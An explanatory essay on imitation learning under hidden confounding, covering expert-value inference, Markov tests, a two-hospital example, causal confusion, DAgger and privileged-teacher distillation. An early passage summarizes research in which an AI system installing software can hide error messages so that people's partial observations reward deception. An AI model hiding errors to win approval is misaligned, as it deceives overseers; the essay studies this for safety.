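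Evidence that shifts the belief by a known amount can distinguish between the two physicians. Suppose a test multiplies the odds of a bacterial infection by 4. If both physicians update by Bayes' rule, their beliefs rise to 0.5 and 0.8, and the differences in value become 4 and 2.2. The first now prescribes 98 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. The calculation fails if the physicians distrust the test or misjudge its accuracy, since we would then have to infer how they update as well. At some point we have to assume something about how people choose. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result that a person's values and their way of choosing can't be learned together without further assumptions.

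Lang and colleagues study a related case, in which people compare pairs of episodes after seeing only part of each. Their choices reveal each episode's expected total reward under their beliefs. In one example, an AI system installs software and can hide error messages. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the system was set to hide errors, so the comparisons determine only an average of the rewards for the two cases. A reward that strongly favours hiding errors fits the comparisons as well as the true one.

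That ambiguity remains even if the learner knows exactly what people believe in each situation. In another example from Lang and colleagues, however, knowing the beliefs is enough to determine every episode's total reward up to a constant. They prove that when the beliefs are enough, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred totals.

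## Checking the assumptions and choosing what further data to collect

Logged data can rule out some of the assumptions behind these methods, but not the assumption that no fresh private information confounds the action. Checking that assumption requires collecting another kind of data.

### What past steps can show

An easy check is to train two models to predict the expert's action, one from the current state alone and one from the state and the history, then compare them on episodes held back from training. If the history reliably helps, the log may lack something lasting, such as frailty or the name of the physician on duty. The expert may also have a memory, like the physician who repeats the first dose for consistency. (Noise that spans several steps has the same effect, and so does a badly fitted state-only model.)

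It also helps to check whether the past predicts the next state once the current state and action are known. If it does, either a hidden variable affects the next state or the environment responds to events further back in the record. An expert's memory alone can't explain this pattern.

In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020), Shi, Wan and colleagues turn this into a formal test. They predict each step from the one before it and also from the one after it, then check whether the two predictions' errors are related. If the test rejects the Markov property, they add the previous step to the state and test again. If the test keeps rejecting however many steps they add, they conclude that there is probably a hidden state.

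The guarantee assumes that the expert acts only on the current state, so the check on actions should come first. If the test stops rejecting this assumption once the state includes three past steps, a clone shouldn't necessarily get those steps as inputs, because it might start latching, which means repeating its own past actions.

A log can pass both checks even if the private information persists over time. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) notes that a patient's frailty behaves like noise drawn independently at each step if the recorded state contains good enough proxies for it, such as age and recent laboratory results.

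### Two hospitals with the same log

If the private information is fresh at each step, the recorded transitions are Markov, and *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) points out that many different interventional transition probabilities fit the same data. In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) construct two models that fit the same data but differ in these probabilities.

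Each day is good or bad for treating a patient, independently of earlier days, and only the physician can tell which. A patient treated on a good day is well the next day, and a patient treated on a bad day is ill the next day. Without treatment, the patient is equally likely to be well or ill the next day.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Good days | 75% | 25% |
| Physician treats on good days | 25% | 75% |
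| Physician treats on bad days | 75% | 25% |
| **In the log:** days with treatment | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| **In the log:** well on the day after treatment | 50% | 50% |
| Well the next day if someone imposes treatment | 75% | 25% |

Hospitals A and B produce identical logs, even though the logs include the patient's health, so no statistical test on a log can determine which hospital it came from. In both logs, the past does not predict anything, and patients are well half the time under the physician's care. A clone that treats on 37.5 per cent of days would keep patients well 59 per cent of the time in hospital A and 41 per cent in hospital B.

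One can still ask how strong the hidden influence would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose the private information changes the odds of the expert's action by at most a factor of Γ. Then

T(s, x, s′) ≥ T_log(s, x, s′) × [P(x | s) + (1 − P(x | s))/Γ].

Applying this to both possible next states gives the following bounds on how often imposed treatment would leave a patient well. (The calculation is not in the paper.)

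| Γ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 45% | 55% |
| 2 | 34% | 66% |
| 5 | 25% | 75% |
| No limit | 19% | 81% |

The two hospitals require a Γ of 5, and they are exactly at the ends of that row. One can't determine Γ from the log, but one can compare it with how much a recorded variable, such as a blood test, changes the physician's odds. If an unrecorded impression of the patient could plausibly change those odds as much as the most influential blood test does, Γ should be at least that large.

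### Signs of trouble

The imitator's behaviour gives further clues, though most of them have several explanations.

| Sign | Possible causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Low error on logged data, poor results in use | Missing information, latching, drift into unfamiliar situations, or reliance on the wrong feature | Ask what the expert would do in the situations that the imitator reaches |
| The imitator repeats its early actions | Latching, or using the previous action as a shortcut | Set the first action at random and see whether later ones follow it despite contrary feedback |
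| Results change when one adds a covariate | The covariate carries private information, is a collider, or is an effect of earlier actions | Place it in the causal diagram, since the log often can't settle the question |
| Estimates shift with the assumed noise horizon | The horizon was too short, or the instrument is now too weak | Lengthen the horizon step by step and see whether the estimates settle or scatter |

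In the first row, if the imitator's actions differ from the expert's answers, it has learned the wrong policy for those situations. If it matches the expert's average behaviour there but still performs worse, the likely cause is private information that affects the outcome. For the last row, *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* notes that data generally can't verify the horizon, although independence tests can rule out some choices.

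### Causal confusion

An imitator can also fail when it sees everything the demonstrator saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the log, the light predicts braking very well, because a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next. A clone that learns to brake when the light is on has a low error on the log, but on the road it never starts to brake. A clone that can't see the dashboard has to watch for pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

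Causal confusion occurs when the imitator sees everything the expert used but relies on a feature that the expert ignored. The remedy is to give the imitator fewer inputs, whereas an imitator that lacks information the expert had needs more.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs in two control tasks and three Atari games. The clones then needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the clone's error on held-out data and its game score.

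They also cite an experiment with simulated cars in which adding the car's past positions improved predictions of the expert's actions but raised the average number of collisions from 3.4 to 6.5. This is weaker evidence for causal confusion in particular, because the images may have lacked something the expert used, in which case the cars could have been latching. If the current image had contained everything the expert used, a good enough model with enough data would have gained nothing from the past positions.

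Their remedy looks for the inputs that the expert really used:

1. Train one network on randomly masked inputs and tell it which inputs are masked, so that it contains a policy for every subset.
2. Run these policies and record each episode's total reward, or ask the expert about the states where the policies disagree most.
3. Estimate from the results how much each input helps, and keep the ones that do.

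With rewards, the method found the correct inputs in both control tasks within tens of episodes. With expert queries, it needed far fewer queries than DAgger, which took hundreds in one control task and tens of thousands in the other to reach similar rewards. In the Atari games, the method worked with rewards but not with expert queries, probably because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect guide to scoring well. The method needs inputs that separate the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, which raw images don't.

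*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) reduces what the remedy requires. It finds and masks confusing features by intervening on the state in which an episode starts, without querying the expert. The same problem can also occur when robots learn rewards from people's preferences between trajectories. In experiments by Tien and colleagues, described in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the learned rewards relied on the wrong features even when there were many comparisons.

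### Asking the expert about the imitator's situations

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", runs the imitator and collects the expert's answers about what to do in the situations it reaches. It adds these answers to the original log, retrains the imitator, and repeats. A log alone can't show what the expert would do after the imitator's own actions.

*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps. The robot pushes objects aside to free a target, and its own arm often blocks the camera. The teacher is a simulated policy with access to every object's position at all times. The student has a memory, a partial view and a plan that the teacher made before the episode.

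| Training data | Labels | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own episodes | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Teacher's own episodes | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| States the student reached | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Both, after three rounds of DAgger | 111,555 | 90.7% |

The teacher succeeded in 96.7 per cent of scenes. On a real robot, the teacher succeeded in 95 per cent of trials and the student in 90 per cent. But the teacher had to withdraw the arm about 17 times per trial to see all the objects, and took 193 seconds compared with the student's 67. The student would be the better system for many users.

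Researchers can query a simulated expert any number of times for free, but a physician's time is expensive, and someone has to let a partly trained policy act before the physician can comment on the results.

Expert queries help even when the expert has no private information. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, study learners that see the full state but are too simple to represent the expert's policy. Let Q_E(s, x) be the expected total reward from taking action x in state s and following the expert afterwards. The expert's lead over an imitator with policy π is

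Σₜ E_π[Σₓ (π_E(x | sₜ) − π(x | sₜ)) Q_E(sₜ, x)].

The outer average is over states the imitator reaches, so computing it requires knowing what the expert would choose in those states. The OVI algorithm chooses the policy one step at a time. The policy for the earlier steps determines which states come next, and the algorithm then queries the expert in those states. It looks for a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under every value function the learner can represent.

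This works if one of those functions is Q_E, which can be much simpler than the expert's policy. For example, if an expert switches between two equally good drugs in a complicated pattern, the policy is complicated but the value of each drug is easy to represent. Viano and colleagues prove that no method using only a log can exploit this simplicity in general. In their experiments, OVI beat cloning and DAgger by the widest margins when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

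The theorem doesn't extend to private information. If Q_E depends on frailty, an imitator without data on frailty can't represent Q_E. An improvement after querying the expert is therefore weak evidence that private information was the problem.

### What a privileged teacher can't pass on

Robotics and language-model researchers often create the information gap on purpose by training a student model on the outputs of a teacher that has more information. This lets them observe directly which problems extra labels can't fix.

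*PAST* (2026) describes a teacher that always succeeds at a task but cannot improve its student. The student writes ten random bits and succeeds only if all ten are the same, which happens about 0.2 per cent of the time. The teacher is given the student's last bit in advance and recommends that bit at every position, so it always succeeds when it writes its own answer. Without that information, each recommendation is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The student already chooses its bits with those probabilities, so training changes nothing.

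With real images, the effect can be worse than no learning. *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines vision-language models trained to match a teacher that sees an enlarged crop of the relevant part of the image. Seeing the crop raised the untrained model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 50.6 to 77.2 per cent.

The students learned the teacher's confidence but not its ability to see the images. Four published student models answered yes to false claims about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the model they started from. They also used the zoom tool on only 7 to 59 per cent of questions, while the original model used it on every question.

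Dai and colleagues trace this to the limit that Hossain and colleagues proved for mathematics problems. Under that limit, the student can at best learn the teacher's average over the cases that the student can't tell apart. A better view would help the student, but the teacher already has one and so never demonstrates how to get it.

In this case the student's own image already contained the missing information. Dai and colleagues therefore rewarded the student for zooming in on the region the teacher had seen, and used the student's wrong answers to teach it when to zoom. The smaller of their two models scored 5.5 points higher on average than a student trained only to match the teacher, and still used the zoom tool 87 per cent of the time.

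Randomness in the environment also limits what a student policy can copy from a better-informed teacher. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, trained simulated walking robots that received only the last three camera images to imitate a teacher with access to the exact state. As they added random motor noise, imitation became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning. The noise keeps creating new uncertainty about the state, which the student can never fully resolve from the images.

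Song and colleagues define the student's uncertainty at each step as 1 minus the probability of the most likely state given the history, averaged over histories. If the student's beliefs are accurate, the share of the maximum total reward it loses is at most twice the sum of these uncertainties. For example, with an uncertainty of 0.01 at each of ten steps, it loses at most 20%. They also found that a teacher trained with extra motor noise could be better to copy, probably because its actions depended less sharply on the exact state.

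Some language models learn from a copy of themselves that is given extra information. The critical review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) ranks kinds of extra information as riskier the more they presuppose the solution, because a teacher given the answer has nothing left to work out. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that such training can make reasoning models check and correct themselves less.

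### Letting the imitator explore

An imitator that acts in the environment can collect data on the effects of its actions. Vuorio and colleagues use such data to avoid latching when the private information is a context that lasts for the whole episode. A policy that doesn't know the context explores the environment, and a network learns to infer the context from how the environment responds. Because the exploring policy's choices carry no information about the context, the network learns not to treat actions as evidence of it. The network then estimates the context of each logged expert episode, and the imitator clones the expert given that estimate.

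They tested the method on a lunar lander with two controls that might be swapped, a running robot with an unknown target speed, and a four-legged robot with an unknown destination. It clearly beat ordinary cloning on all three tasks. It matched DAgger on two and came close on the third, without querying the expert. GAIL, which also trains in the environment, did better than cloning only on the lander.

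The method works only if the context stays fixed and affects something the imitator can observe. The experiments used an unlimited supply of expert episodes.

Exploration is also a quick way to tell the two hospitals apart. If someone imposed treatment on eleven days chosen in advance, the majority outcome would identify the right hospital about 97 per cent of the time, while even an unlimited log would do no better than guessing. But if the hospital were B, the treatment would leave the patient ill after about eight of those days. Asking the physicians would be safer but wouldn't distinguish the hospitals, since both would recommend treatment on 37.5 per cent of days.

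### Recording what the expert sees

A few weeks of notes on whether each day looked good or bad would also distinguish the hospitals, since 75 per cent of days are good in one and 25 per cent in the other. No patient would get a treatment the physician didn't choose. The notes would also reveal the full policy and, if nothing else confounds the action, the effects of whatever actions the expert takes in each condition. They are worth collecting even if the deployed imitator will never see U, because they show how much it will lose as a result.

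It is hard to know what to record. The expert may not be able to say what private information they used, and a variable that changes at every step must be measured at every step. An easier first test is to have the expert work from the imitator's inputs alone, for example by asking physicians to prescribe for past patients using only their records. If their choices hardly change, the private information probably had little influence on them, and a clone that does badly is more likely to be relying on the wrong feature.

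If the physicians' choices do change, the new prescriptions are better training data for an imitator than the old ones, because the physicians wrote them without private information. Mammadov and colleagues build the same restriction into a simulated teacher. A physician who can't see the patient may also order a walking test before prescribing, a step the original log would never have contained.
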